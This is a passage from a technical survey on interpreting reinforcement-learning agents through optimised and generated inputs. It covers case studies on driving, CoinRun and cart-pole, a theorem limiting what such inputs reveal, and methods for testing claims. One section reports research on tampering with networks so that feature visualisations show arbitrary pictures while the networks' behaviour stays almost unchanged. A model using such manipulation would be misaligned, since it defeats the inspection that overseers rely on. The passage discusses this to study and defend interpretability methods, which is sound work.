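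That interpretation needs a further check, because the published image shows only the object-type map from the first time step. A car or pedestrian could appear in a later map, or the agent could be responding to something in the depth or grey images. Putting the agent on an empty road in the simulator would test the interpretation more directly.

In the second experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent among "reasonable pedestrians", who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then searched for states with a low predicted return and displayed 16 samples. The samples included other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent had not learned how serious such a collision would be. To test this, they moved the agent to a simulator with "distracted pedestrians", who crossed while looking at their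 phones, and it ran people over.

The suspicion was correct, but the missing pedestrians were weak evidence for it. If each sample had a 17 per cent chance of showing a near-collision, 16 independent samples would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The generator might also fail to draw a near-collision for several reasons, even if the agent assigned near-collisions a very low value.

The most direct reason is that the generator was trained on the agent's own frames, and careful pedestrians rarely step in front of a car. An event with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each frame would be missing from 10,000 independent frames 37 per cent of the time. Consecutive frames are also very similar, so a recording contains fewer separate situations than frames.

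Another reason is that the penalty R discourages rare states, even when the generator can draw them. Suppose one number in the code controls whether an object appears, and the generator draws the object whenever that number is high enough. With a standard deviation of 1, setting the mean at the threshold adds about 0.8 to R for an object that appears in one frame in ten, but about 4.8 for an object that appears in one frame in 1,000. If α = 1, the search will include the rarer object only if it improves the target by more than 4.8.

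The generator can also lose objects that the agent wrongly ignores, because the terms that preserve detail depend on what the agent uses. If pedestrians hardly affect the agent's outputs, the saliency map gives them little weight and the output-matching term does little to preserve them. A small pedestrian could then disappear from the redrawn frames, as the ball does in Pong.

One check is to pass near-collision frames from the second simulator through the generator. If the pedestrian disappears from the output, the original samples could never have shown the danger. Another check is to train a second agent among distracted pedestrians and repeat the search. If the method can detect that an agent has learned about this danger, near-collisions should appear among the second agent's low-value states.

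Changing the simulator also can't show how reliable the method is. An agent that has never encountered a careless pedestrian would probably hit one whatever its generated samples looked like, so the experiment confirms a flaw that was already likely given the training conditions.

### How new are the generated states?

Generated states are most useful if they go beyond the recorded frames, since otherwise a researcher could search the recordings instead. Rupprecht and colleagues measured this by finding the closest training frame to each generated sample and counting the pixels that differed by at least 25 per cent. They found that 99 per cent of the samples differed in more than a tenth of their pixels, 73 per cent in more than a fifth and 16 per cent in more than three-tenths. On average, samples differed in a quarter of their pixels, which the researchers consider high because the road,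 buildings and sky have a similar layout in every frame.

This is good evidence that the generator doesn't just copy its training frames, but it doesn't show that the new states are possible or important. The difference is relative, so changing a dark pixel from 0.04 to 0.05 counts, and slight blurring or a small shift in shade could affect many pixels. But moving a pedestrian from the pavement into the car's path might change only 1 per cent of them. A fairer comparison would also measure how far new real frames are from their closest training frames. If those also differ in a quarter of their pixels, the generated states are no more unusual than new real frames.

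They also compared a generated Seaquest frame with two recorded ones. The recorded frame with the smallest pixel difference was not very informative, because the background dominated the comparison. The recorded frame with the closest target score showed the submarine in a similar situation, but with the enemies in different places. That difference is closer to the kind of novelty a researcher wants, although this is only one example.

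### Sequences for agents with memory

A generator of single observations can't show behaviour that develops over time, such as braking because of a sign that the agent passed ten steps earlier. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft by a group that includes Lee Sharkey, addresses this. It also points out that an agent can use its surroundings as memory. For example, if the agent switches on a light, the light can affect its later actions even if its network stores nothing about the switch.

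The group trained a recurrent VAE to simulate CoinRun, with the frozen agent inside the decoder. At each step, the simulator generates a frame, the agent selects an action, and the simulator uses that action to generate the next frame. The whole loop is differentiable, so the search can calculate how a change to the code affects the agent many steps later. The agent's memory also develops from the generated frames, so the researcher doesn't have to set it to zero or copy it from a rollout.

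In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a slide presentation from the same project, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues describe several targets for these sequences. They searched for sequences that had a high or low value estimate, whose value rose or fell between the first and second halves, or that produced a specified series of actions. They also maximised and minimised the activity of single units in the agent's memory. A fall in value is a particularly useful target because it can reveal situations that start well and then unexpectedly go wrong.

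The draft reports that the simulated game stayed roughly realistic when the group replaced the trained agent with an untrained one or a program that always jumped right. This suggests the simulator learned how the game responds to actions instead of memorising one agent's behaviour. Most single memory units were hard to interpret. Patterns of activity across several units looked more meaningful, but the draft has a placeholder where it should say what they represent.

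The method has considerable practical limits even in this simple game. The group turned off CoinRun's background images to make the game easier to simulate, and some sequences continued after the character had reached the coin. The simulations also follow only the agent's most probable action at each step, so they can miss failures that begin with a less likely action. The draft still lacks many figures and statistics, so it is better evidence that the method can be built than that its findings are reliable.

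### Searching the simulator's own states

If a simulator is available, a researcher can avoid training a generator by searching over the simulator's settings. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called REACT, which varies the agent's starting position, runs the frozen policy from there and scores the resulting trajectory. Because the simulator produces every frame, small objects don't disappear and each state follows from the previous one.

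REACT uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It encodes each starting position as a string of bits and begins with ten random strings. In each of 40 generations, it creates new candidates by flipping bits or combining parts of two strings, then keeps the ten with the highest scores.

The score rewards a trajectory for differing from the others in the set. One part measures the distance between its path and the nearest other path. The other part compares trajectories by the share of available positions they visit and the average probability the policy gave to the actions they took. For example, a trajectory with values of 0.10 and 0.90 is 0.30 away from one with values of 0.06 and 0.60. REACT therefore looks for a varied set of behaviours, not the state that maximises a particular output. To use the same approach for input optimisation, a researcher could replace the score with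 the lowest value estimate, or the highest action margin, reached during the trajectory.

Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on policies for two grid worlds and a simulated robot arm. Their main measure, fidelity, is the average distance of the trajectories' total rewards from a common average, with longer trajectories counting for more. A high score means that these rewards varied widely, not that the trajectories represent the policy accurately.

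| Task | Training steps | REACT | Random starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 35,000 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes | 150,000 | 2.13 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm | 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm | 100,000 | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm | 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

REACT clearly outperformed random starts for the two grid policies and the least trained robot-arm policy. For the two better-trained arm policies, its average was slightly lower than that of random starts, and the reported ranges overlap. Altmann and colleagues suggest that a mature policy behaves so consistently that changing its starting position has little effect on its rewards. REACT's trajectories still covered more of the space around the arm, which could help a researcher check that the policy works throughout that space.

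On the open grid, the agent stood still from some starting positions, which is easy to miss when every episode begins in the same place. Random search didn't always find these positions, but the grid has only 81 starting cells, so a researcher could test them all. Searching makes more sense for the robot arm, where nine bits for each of three coordinates give about 134 million starting positions.

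Running the simulator forward doesn't guarantee that the starting state could occur in normal operation. A cart-pole simulator would probably calculate a valid trajectory from the corner in the earlier example, where the cart moves right at 3 and the pole tips right at 3. The researcher can avoid this by beginning from the environment's normal starting states and searching over disturbances that could occur during an episode, such as a knock to the cart.

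The simulator's rules also limit what the search can find. REACT changes only the agent's starting position and, optionally, its goal. In the driving example, it could move the car closer to a crossing, but the simulator's rules would still make the pedestrians cross carefully. To find the failure with distracted pedestrians, the researcher would have to let the search change how the pedestrians behave.

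## Why is a realistic optimised input still not an explanation?

A realistic optimised input shows one situation in which the policy strongly prefers an action or predicts an extreme return. To explain the policy, a researcher also needs to know what it does in other situations and which parts of the observation it depends on. A single extreme case reveals little about either, even if the environment could produce it. Experiments and a proof about image networks support this conclusion, but some apply to agents more directly than others.

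### Extreme inputs and ordinary decisions

Suppose a driving policy receives two numbers, A and B, each between −3 and 3, and its margin for braking is

m = A + 5·max(0, B − 2).

The highest margin is 8, at A = 3 and B = 3, and B supplies 5 of the 8 points. B has no effect until it exceeds 2. If that happens in one time step per thousand, then in the other 99.9 per cent of decisions the policy brakes exactly when A is positive, even though the optimised input makes B look like the main reason for braking.

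Even when B exceeds 2, it often doesn't change the action. Suppose that in those steps A is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and B anywhere between 2 and 3. Half the time A is positive and the policy would brake anyway. In the other half, B outweighs A 70 per cent of the time. B therefore changes the action in 35 per cent of these rare steps, or about one decision in 2,900 overall.

B could still be the most important input if a high value means someone is standing in the road. The optimised input shows that the policy can respond to B. How often it does so depends on the environment and the agent's behaviour, which the search does not account for.

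An extreme input can also leave out a common cause. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the concern that maximally activating images may miss features that produce, say, 70 per cent of the highest response. For a policy, 70 per cent may be more than enough to decide the action. Let p measure how clearly a pedestrian is visible and r how clearly a red light is visible, each from 0 to 1, and let the braking margin be

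m = max(10p, 7r) − 5.

The best optimised input has p = 1 and a margin of 5, whatever the value of r. A clear red light on its own gives a margin of 2, so the policy brakes for it too. If the car meets a hundred red lights for every pedestrian, the best optimised input omits the cause of nearly all the car's braking. Restarting the optimisation from different inputs would reveal the red light, since about 35 per cent of uniformly random starts would end there.

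### Enough for an action, but not required

An input is sufficient for braking if it makes the policy brake. A feature of that input is necessary only if the policy would not brake without it. In the last example, the pedestrian is sufficient but not necessary.

Features that appear together make this harder to judge. Suppose every car in a generator's training frames has its brake lights on, so the generator always draws the two together. Let c be 1 if there is a car ahead and r be 1 if there is a red light, with each 0 otherwise. The table shows the braking margins of three possible policies.

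| Braking margin | Neither | Car only | Red light only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2r − 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2·max(c, r) − 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2·min(c, r) − 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The generator can produce only images with both a car and lit brake lights, or with neither, so the search returns a car with its brake lights on for all three policies. Only the policy with margin 2·max(c, r) − 1 would brake for a parked car with its lights off. The policy with margin 2r − 1 does not respond to cars, even though its optimised image contains one.

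*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for image classifiers. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the optimised image for a unit that detects grass might show a realistic cow in a field. *Feature Visualization* warns more generally that strong constraints on the search carry this risk.

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six units in an image classifier that contributed most to its label for a photograph, optimised an image to activate them, and checked whether the classifier gave that image the same label. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so 92 per cent of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11 per cent of the time, but this rose to 99 per cent when they used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses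 a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The high figures show that the optimised images usually contain enough to produce the label, but they don't show that the classifier would change its label for a photograph without those features.

A feature can be active for a class without being necessary for recognising it. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) describes a feature of an image classifier that was often active for both churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches. Flovik suggests that the classifier has other ways to recognise a church, such as stained glass and steeples. Similarly, an agent that can recognise a hazard in several ways could behave much the same when one of the features that respond to the hazard is suppressed.

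### One observation, many time steps

Two policies can share an optimised input but behave very differently over time. Consider two cart-pole policies whose margins for pushing right are

m₁ = 4θ + ω

m₂ = 4θ + 0.001ω,

where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. In any box of permitted values, both margins are highest when the pole leans as far right as possible and is tipping right as fast as possible. A search that runs to the end returns the same observation for both.

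With m₁, if the pole is swinging quickly back towards vertical, the policy reverses its push before the pole gets there, which slows the swing. With m₂, the policy responds almost entirely to the angle, so it keeps pushing until the pole has passed vertical. Each push lasts a full time step, so the policy also reacts slightly late, and the swings grow until the pole falls. The important difference between the policies appears when the pole leans one way and moves the other, which it does not do at the optimised input.

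#### Predicted return and the choice of action

Inputs that maximise a predicted return can mislead in another way. Suppose an agent has two actions with Q-values

Q(left) = 10c + d

Q(right) = 10c − d,

where c and d range from −1 to 1. The highest possible Q-value is 11, and c supplies 10 of it. But c raises both Q-values equally, so the agent's choice depends only on whether d is positive or negative. In a game, c might represent the number of lives left, which affects the expected score whatever the agent does next.

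The gap is wider when a separate critic predicts return, as in the cart-pole agent that Kirtas and colleagues trained. After training, changing the critic's weights could change its optimised inputs without affecting the agent's actions.

The value estimate for an input can be high simply because reward will arrive whatever the agent does, so a high-value input does not reliably show what the agent "wants". Evidence that an agent pursues something has to come from its actions.

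### Altered networks and misleading images

The examples so far assume that nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues showed that deliberate changes can make optimised images unrelated to a network's normal behaviour. They altered image classifiers so that the optimised images for chosen units showed arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa. One classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, and another's did not change. On two other photo collections, the altered networks matched the originals' answers at least 98.6 per cent of the time.

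This kind of manipulation is possible because a search that starts from noise passes through images that look nothing like photographs, and a network can respond to those images differently from how it responds to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added components to the network, which an inspector might notice. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) achieved a similar effect by training the network further, without changing its architecture. In small networks, the optimised image matched the chosen picture almost perfectly. In a larger convolutional network, it reproduced distinctive parts of the picture but not the whole composition. The method also worked to some extent on vision transformers.

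Bareeva and colleagues also report a simple defence that recovers what the altered feature really responds to. But defences may not work for long. Geirhos and colleagues expect that a known manipulation would be easy to detect, and that people would then design new ones to avoid detection. They also note that other researchers have manipulated recorded examples, so comparing these with optimised images is not a complete safeguard.

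Neither study tested an agent, but policies probably have the same weakness, because a search from noise also goes outside the range of normal game screens. The weakness can arise without bad intent, as the two policies in the earlier example of neighbouring pixels show.

Restricting the search to realistic states makes its result harder to manipulate. If the search considers only states the agent visits, nobody can change the result without changing the policy's scores in at least one of those states. A generator offers less protection, because the agent may respond differently to generated frames and real ones. For example, the Q\*bert agent that Rupprecht and colleagues tested scored less than half its usual total when it played from redrawn frames.

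### Do ordinary networks treat optimised images differently?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered classifier, Inception-V1. They reasoned that if an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and measured how similarly the images and photographs activated every layer. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

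The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, an optimised image of a cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose in the last third.

To check whether any unusual image would score badly, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one made up entirely of classes the network had never seen. In most layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to ordinary photographs, so an ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the result.

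The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is good evidence that an image can strongly activate the right output even when its activations in most of the network don't resemble those of real examples. But the experiment examined only the output units of one network and one way of producing the images, which is too little to support their broader conclusion that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images.

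The comparison would be harder to apply to a policy. Photographs of cats share visible features, but two observations that lead to the same action may not. A Seaquest agent might move left to collect a diver in one frame and to avoid an enemy in another. If two "left" frames are no more alike inside the network than a "left" frame and a "right" one, the scale has no useful upper end.

A similar problem could still arise in agents, because random noise may turn on units that stay off throughout play, such as the dead units in Norton's Atari agents.

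### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a result about what anyone can infer from optimised inputs. Suppose a function takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. A user learns which inputs give the lowest and highest outputs, and what those outputs are, then tries to predict the function's output for other inputs.

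Guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the gap between them. By the theorem, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any method and any network, there is another network with the same highest and lowest points on which the method's largest error is at least half the gap.

Two policies can have the same optimised inputs but respond very differently to other inputs. Let x be the closeness of an obstacle to a car, from 0 for far away to 1 for touching. A cautious policy's probability of braking rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 0.5, and then to 1 at x = 1. A late-braking policy's probability rises from 0 to only 0.01 over the first half of that range, and then to 1 at x = 1. Minimising the probability of braking gives x = 0 for both policies, and maximising it gives x = 1, with the same probabilities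 at each. These results don't show how either policy responds at x = 0.5, where any single estimate of the braking probability would be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

Knowing more about the function does not always help:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its other values? | Can the user tell whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
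| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear, with several inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |

The theorem carries over to policies more directly than the experiments do, because it does not depend on images. An action probability lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher can rescale a logit or value estimate to that range if it is bounded over the permitted inputs. The theorem also covers some policies designed to be interpretable, such as the cart-pole network that Kirtas and colleagues trained without negative weights. That network's logits only rise with the inputs, but according to the table, this does not make its optimised inputs a reliable guide.

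#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a misleading function always exists, but not how often training produces one, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. They argue that the counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce. The two braking policies support this, since an agent could plausibly learn either one.

The theorem also assumes that the user sees only two inputs and their outputs. A researcher who has the policy's weights can run it at x = 0.5 and see whether it brakes. The theorem therefore limits only what someone can infer from the optimised inputs alone. Collecting more optimised inputs doesn't remove the problem in general, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ between those peaks.

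The theorem does not apply in some restricted settings. For the earlier linear cart-pole policy, with inputs restricted to a ball of radius 1, multiplying the optimised input by its margin of 4.15 recovers all four weights and therefore the whole policy.

Searching within a box reveals much less about the weights than searching within a ball. The weights in that example were (0.1, 0.5, 4, 1), and the search ended at the corner (2.4, 3, 0.21, 3) with a margin of 5.58. Weights of (0.1, 1.4, 4, 0.1) give the same corner and margin, although they make cart velocity far more important than the pole's angular velocity. For a policy with ReLU units, even the result for a ball applies only within a region where the network is linear.

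A known limit on how steeply the braking probability changes with closeness can also help. If the probability can change by no more than 0.12 for each 0.1 of closeness, it must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0.5 and be at least 0.64 at x = 0.7. But the researcher would have to establish that limit separately, and no such limit holds for an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, because it switches abruptly from one action to another.

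There is also tentative evidence that simpler units are easier for people to understand. Across 84 units in Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues found that people interpreted a unit more accurately when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and the measured straightness of the whole search path showed no relationship with accuracy.

### Do optimised images help people predict a network?

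Optimised images can be useful in practice even without a worst-case guarantee, but Borowski and colleagues found that recorded photographs were more useful. They showed people images that strongly activated part of Inception-V1, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only one example image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for photographs.

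Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Natural photographs were still more helpful even for units the researchers picked because their optimised images looked especially clear.

The test may have favoured photographs, because the new images were also photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a task that more directly tests the main argument for optimisation, that it isolates the causes of a response. They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different area, and asked which would activate the unit more strongly. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell.

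People were right 68 per cent of the time with optimised images, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of example, and 60 per cent with no examples. Optimised images therefore helped a little, but there was no sign that people understood causes better with them than with recorded photographs.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't rule out people predicting some networks well. They also don't settle how useful optimised inputs are for agents. People would probably do worse with the unreadable images that direct pixel optimisation usually produces for a policy. But recorded examples are less complete for an agent than for an image classifier.

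### Optimised inputs as a source of hypotheses

The best reply to these criticisms is that an optimised input is meant to suggest a hypothesis, not confirm one. *Feature Visualization* itself says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other methods.

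Flovik used an optimised image to help name a feature in an image classifier. The image showed the characteristic texture of golf balls, which suggested that the feature represented them. To find out what such features do, Flovik changed the classifier's weights. Strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the label of an ambiguous picture from "church" to "golf ball", and suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero, with little effect on other classes. The evidence about cause and effect came from these changes, not from the optimised image.

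The Seaquest result from Rupprecht and colleagues is similar, in that generated images suggested a flaw and rollouts confirmed it. If the images had been misleading, the rollouts would have easily corrected the mistake.

This reply is persuasive when a check is easy and someone does it. It is weaker when a convincing image leads researchers to test one idea and overlook others, such as the red light in the earlier braking example. Recorded examples can also suggest hypotheses, and people in the study by Borowski and colleagues made better predictions with them than with optimised inputs. The case for optimised inputs is therefore strongest for situations the recordings don't include.

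## How can a claim drawn from an optimised input be tested?

To test a claim, a researcher has to specify which observations it covers, what the policy will do in them if the claim is true, and which result would count against it. "The policy brakes for pedestrians" is too vague, because almost any result fits it. A testable version is "In recorded frames with a pedestrian in the car's path and no other reason to stop, the policy brakes at least 90 per cent of the time, and erasing the pedestrian ends the braking in at least 80 per cent of those frames." The first half tests whether a pedestrian is sufficient for braking, and the second whether one is necessary. The researcher should choose both thresholds in advance and use frames that played no part in suggesting the claim.

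The researcher can test the claim by repeating the search on an untrained network, comparing the result with recorded observations, changing one feature of real observations, recreating the situation in a simulator, or altering the network itself. These tests are listed in rough order of strength.

### Repeating the search on an untrained network

If an explanation looks the same for a trained network and one that has learned nothing, it can't show what the trained network learned. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* reports that when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights or its training labels in 2018, some saliency methods still gave the same results.

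A researcher can test the claim by repeating the search on the same network with fresh random weights, keeping the starting points, limits and generator the same. This check matters most with a generator, which can produce pedestrians whatever the policy has learned. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 12 of 20 searches on a trained driving policy and in 9 of 20 on untrained ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time, so the generator may have supplied most of the pedestrians.

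The comparison with an untrained network can also be unfair. Suppose the generator's code is a single number c, the policy's output is kc, and the search subtracts a penalty of ½c² to discourage unusual frames. The search then ends at c = k. If k is 2 for the trained policy and 0.2 for the untrained one, the untrained result will be close to an average frame because the penalty outweighs the weak output. One remedy is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which destroys what the network learned without changing the sizes of the weights.

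Passing this test shows only that training affected the result. The claim about pedestrians could still be wrong.

### Checking against recorded play

The CoinRun researchers relied on recorded frames after their pixel searches produced only clouds of colour. They sampled a few thousand observations, spaced well apart, and recorded the activity of a middle layer with 32 channels. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate that activity as a sum of 16 recurring patterns. For each pattern, they displayed the patches of screen where it was strongest, and limited how many patches could come from the same position to vary the examples.

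They labelled the patterns by hand. Some labels were specific, such as "coin" or "left end of platform", and others mixed, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". They also found the strongest example separately for each screen position, which showed that the coin pattern also responded to a white square in the top left corner. The game draws this square when the character is running right at full speed, and a label based only on the coin patches would have left out this response.

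To test a claim with recordings, the researcher needs to compare how often the policy responds when the feature is present and when it is absent. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 50 of 10,000 frames and the policy brakes in 45 of them, but brakes in only 995 of the other 9,950. Braking is then nine times as common with a pedestrian, which supports the claim that the policy brakes for pedestrians. But if 40 of those 45 frames also contain a red light, the policy may be braking for the light instead.

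### Changing one feature of a real observation

The researcher can separate the effect of the pedestrian from that of the red light by erasing one and leaving the other. The edit itself may also affect the policy, so a good control is to erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame. The researcher can also test the claim by adding a pedestrian to an empty road.

#### Counterfactual states

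Editing frames by hand is slow, but a generator can do it automatically. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* trains an encoder to describe a frame while leaving out information that reveals the agent's action. The generator receives this description and a set of action probabilities, so it has to use the probabilities to draw the parts of the frame related to the action. Changing the probabilities produces a similar frame for a different action. In one Space Invaders example, removing an enemy changes the agent's choice from moving left and shooting to moving right.

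In a user study, people without machine-learning expertise identified a flawed agent more effectively with these generated images than with similar frames from the real game or no explanation. The images are still better for suggesting a cause than for confirming one, because the generator can change several objects at once, including some that merely accompany the new action. To test a suggested cause, the researcher has to make each change separately and run the agent on the result. The method also explains single decisions and does not address their long-term effects.

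#### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a policy's output among the features of one observation. Each feature's share is the average change in output when it is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. The policy still needs a value for each hidden feature. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses values that occur alongside the known features in the agent's own play, because arbitrary values could produce observations the agent never encounters.

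That choice can credit a feature that does not affect the policy. Take the earlier policy whose braking margin is 2r − 1, where r is 1 for a red light and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car ahead and a red light always appear together, in half of all frames. With both features hidden, the average margin is 0. If the car is revealed first, it implies a red light, so the margin rises to 1 and revealing the light adds nothing. If the light is revealed first, it gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half the credit, although the policy does not respond to cars. Filling the gaps independently would correctly give the car no credit, but it would require running the policy on combinations that never occur in the recordings.

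Qian and colleagues also trained simple models to copy an agent's actions, and their results show why matching actions is a weak test. For a DQN agent that lands a spacecraft, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of the agent's return. A logistic regression matched fewer actions, 73.0 per cent, but earned 198.4 per cent of the return. A few disagreements at critical moments can affect the return more than many harmless ones. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action at every step, so every copy matched it trivially. For Atari games, the 16 features come from an image network and have no clear meaning, so a high Shapley value for one of them doesn't identify an object.

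#### Predicting the response to new inputs

A claim gains much more support if it correctly predicts the response to an input nobody has tried. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* describes such a test on a small transformer that imitates recorded moves in a grid world. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. The agent's observation enters the network as a sum of learned vectors, one for each visible item at each position.

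The researchers found a direction in these vectors that separated keys from balls at several different positions. They predicted that if the agent started beside a key, adding two balls elsewhere in the first observation would outweigh the key and reverse the turn. The training data contained no such observation. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, for the unaltered observation, to 1, for actually replacing the key with a ball.

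Two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with a maximum of 0.92. The decoys also worked on a second, similar network trained on the same data. Changing the feature directly inside the network had much the same effect as adding decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys worked through that feature.

The feature clearly affects the turn, but "turn towards the matching object" is too simple a description of how the network uses it. A single decoy should have scored about 0.5, but in one case a key scored 0.43 at one position and 0.03 at another. In one arrangement of the objects, reversing the feature did not reverse the agent's preference.

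### Moving the coin in the simulator

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right. The CoinRun researchers found that coins tended to raise their agent's value estimate, so the agent seemed to be trying to reach the coin. A second group tested this by training an agent on ordinary levels and then placing the coin at random, reachable positions.

The agent generally ignored the coin. It still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it was in the way. The original researchers' published agent behaved the same way. When the second group moved the coin in some of the training levels too, agents missed it less often, which suggests that the coin's fixed position had caused the problem.

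An example from the original researchers helps explain the result. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three weightings give the same estimate in ordinary levels, but a coin on its own would add 1, 3 or 0 points. An optimised input containing both objects could not distinguish the three weightings either.

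The value estimate could still have risen in response to the coin even though the policy did not respond to it, so the second group followed the estimate through one episode with a moved coin. The estimate rose far more when the end wall came into view than when the coin did. One episode is weak evidence, but it suggests that both the policy and the value estimate had mainly learned to track the end of the level.

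#### Why extreme examples overstate a feature

The second group also repeated the feature analysis on the changed levels and no longer found a single pattern that picked out coins. A member of the original team cautioned that the new levels came from a version of the game without the speed squares in the corner, so more than the coin's position had changed. The second group had also chosen its patterns afresh from those levels, so the old coin pattern might still have affected the value estimate, but too weakly for the analysis to select it.

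The most important caution for optimised inputs is that an object with only a small effect on a feature can appear in most of its strongest examples. Suppose a feature's score rises by 1 for a platform and by 0.2 for a buzzsaw, and that 100 of 2,000 frames with platforms also contain a buzzsaw. Those 100 frames score 1.2 and the rest score 1, so the top 16 examples all contain buzzsaws, although 95 per cent of the frames with platforms do not. An optimised input has the same bias, because the search adds anything that raises the score, however slightly. Sampling frames from the whole range of scores, as well as the top, would show that the feature also responds to platforms without buzzsaws.

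### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Altering the network tests whether the policy actually uses a feature during play. The CoinRun researchers edited the layer after the one containing their buzzsaw pattern, so that it could no longer receive that pattern. If v is the pattern's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces the activity a with

a − (a · v)v.

For example, if v = (0.8, 0.6) and a = (2, 1), then a · v = 2.2 and the edited activity is (0.24, −0.32), which has no component in the direction of v. They used the same method to make a second agent blind to enemies moving left, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

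| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edit greatly increased buzzsaw failures and had little effect on the others, so the agent did use this pattern to avoid buzzsaws. A general loss of skill would have increased every type of failure. Failures from right-moving enemies rose after the second edit, which is less surprising than it looks because enemies can change direction.

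The last row gives a reference point for judging the size of the effect. Complete blindness would have raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, and the edit raised them by only 12, or 39 per cent as much. The agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not get much past 50 per cent of the effect of complete blindness without harming the agent's other abilities.

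The researchers blinded the agent only to hazards, but the same test could have challenged the claim about coins. If an agent blinded to coins had still finished almost every ordinary level, they would have had reason to doubt that the agent was looking for the coin, even without moving the coin.

### Maze agents with several goals

Testing an agent that has more than one possible goal helps show what a label such as "key detector" leaves out. The researchers who moved the coin also trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star. An optimised image of a yellow gem would not have shown that colour mattered more than shape.

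A more recent study examined an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. The researchers placed each of the four objects at the end of the same short maze and replayed the same moves. The same channels responded to every object at different strengths, whereas a blue-key detector would have responded only to the blue key. The channels' activity also rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next.

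They then altered the network and placed the agent in a maze where it could reach any object directly. Without the alteration, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first, but only 52 per cent of the time.

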